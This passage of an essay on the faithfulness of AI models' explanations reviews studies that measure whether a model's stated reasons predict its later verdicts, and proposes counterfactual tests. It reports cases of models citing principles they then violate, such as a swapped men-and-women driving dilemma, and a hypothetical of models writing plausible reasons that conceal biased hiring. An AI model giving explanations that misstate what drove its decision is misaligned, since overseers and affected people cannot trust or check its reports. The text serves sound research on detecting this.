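Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their choices by applying general beliefs about why people choose things, rather than by observing their own minds. If so, an outsider with the same beliefs could explain the choices equally well. These experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation is poor evidence of what produced a choice, in people as well as in models. They do not show that people are always wrong about their reasons, since the researchers chose situations where the real cause was hard to notice.

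### Does it matter what produced the decision?

One view is that it doesn't matter whether the reasons a system gives explain its decision. If a mathematician guesses a theorem in a dream and later proves it, nobody rejects the theorem because of the dream. Likewise, a good argument for counting brain-dead patients as dead would be just as good if a model had written it to defend a guess. Courts and doctors could use the argument and ignore where it came from.

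This view works well for the theorem because other people can check every step of the proof. The reasons for extending a concept are rarely that conclusive, and a model that can defend either verdict will usually find something relevant to say. If Belinda's insurer learns that paint is not water, it has a reason to refuse her claim. But if the model reached its verdict because of the order of the options, the next customer, whose barrel of beer has burst, can't use that reason to predict what the model will decide.

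Looking at decisions one at a time can also hide what a system is doing. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* discusses a network trained to choose job applicants from records of past appointments, which might learn old biases about race and gender. An employer could have a language model write an acceptable reason for each rejection, and each reason might be true of the applicant. The bias would appear only when someone noticed that applicants of another race had got the job despite the same weakness, which would show that the employer was not applying those reasons to everyone.

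Courts show how a stated reason can guide later decisions even if it did not guide the first. A judge may be moved by sympathy but write an opinion about contract law, and later judges will follow the opinion because it is all they see. A system's stated reasons could work the same way if the system stored them and someone checked its later verdicts against them. Without that check, a good reason supports only the decision it was written for, and people who rely on the system for many decisions need to know which reasons it actually uses.

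### Testing a stated reason on further cases

If a stated reason was really in use, it should help someone predict what the system does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measurement. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts how the first will answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If its accuracy is $A_0$ without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, the gain is

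$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An increase from 70% to 80%, for example, is a gain of one third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases and found that every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. To test for self-knowledge, they replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain for the GPT-5 models fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the gains for the other families fell even less. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of self-knowledge. But the unrelated models' explanations still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit, close to what Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

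In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

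The average gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas like this one. People disagree about many of the dilemmas, which makes them the closest of the seven question sets to unsettled cases. One set of dilemmas is not enough to establish a pattern, but models' reasons may be least informative where people would most want to rely on them.

The model that makes the predictions can also cause errors. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it can predict the answer without relying on the explanation. Mayne partly corrects for this by comparing its predictions with ones made without seeing the explanation. Another check is to have people make the predictions, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did alongside model judges.

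An experimenter can also choose further cases to test one reason. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that does this by editing prompts. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggest the limits of the range. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30 responses. Changing the case, rather than asking the model, gave strong evidence that the names caused the mistake. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another model predict the effects of such edits.

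Suppose a model labels a ventilated patient "dead" and explains that every function of the brain has permanently stopped. It might instead have relied on the loss of consciousness, or on the word "brain-dead" in the record. The same approach could distinguish these possibilities with three further cases.

| New case | All brain functions have stopped | Consciousness will not return | The record says "brain-dead" |
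|---|---|---|---|
| The record says "brain-dead", but the hypothalamus still works | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Permanently unconscious, but breathes unaided; the record does not say "brain-dead" | Alive | Dead | Alive |
| The original patient, with the test results but not the word "brain-dead" | Dead | Dead | Alive |

Each rule predicts a different pattern of verdicts. The experimenter should present each case in a new conversation, because a model that can read its earlier reason may start to follow it. She should also repeat each case, since answers vary by chance. She then compares the verdicts with those the stated reason predicts.

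A match would not prove that the model used the stated reason, because other rules could produce the same three verdicts, just as quus matches plus on small numbers. But a match would make the reason a better guide to the next case, and testing more cases could rule out more of the alternatives. A match also would not show that the reason was good. A model would pass if it consistently declared comatose patients dead whenever the hospital needed their beds and gave that as its reason.
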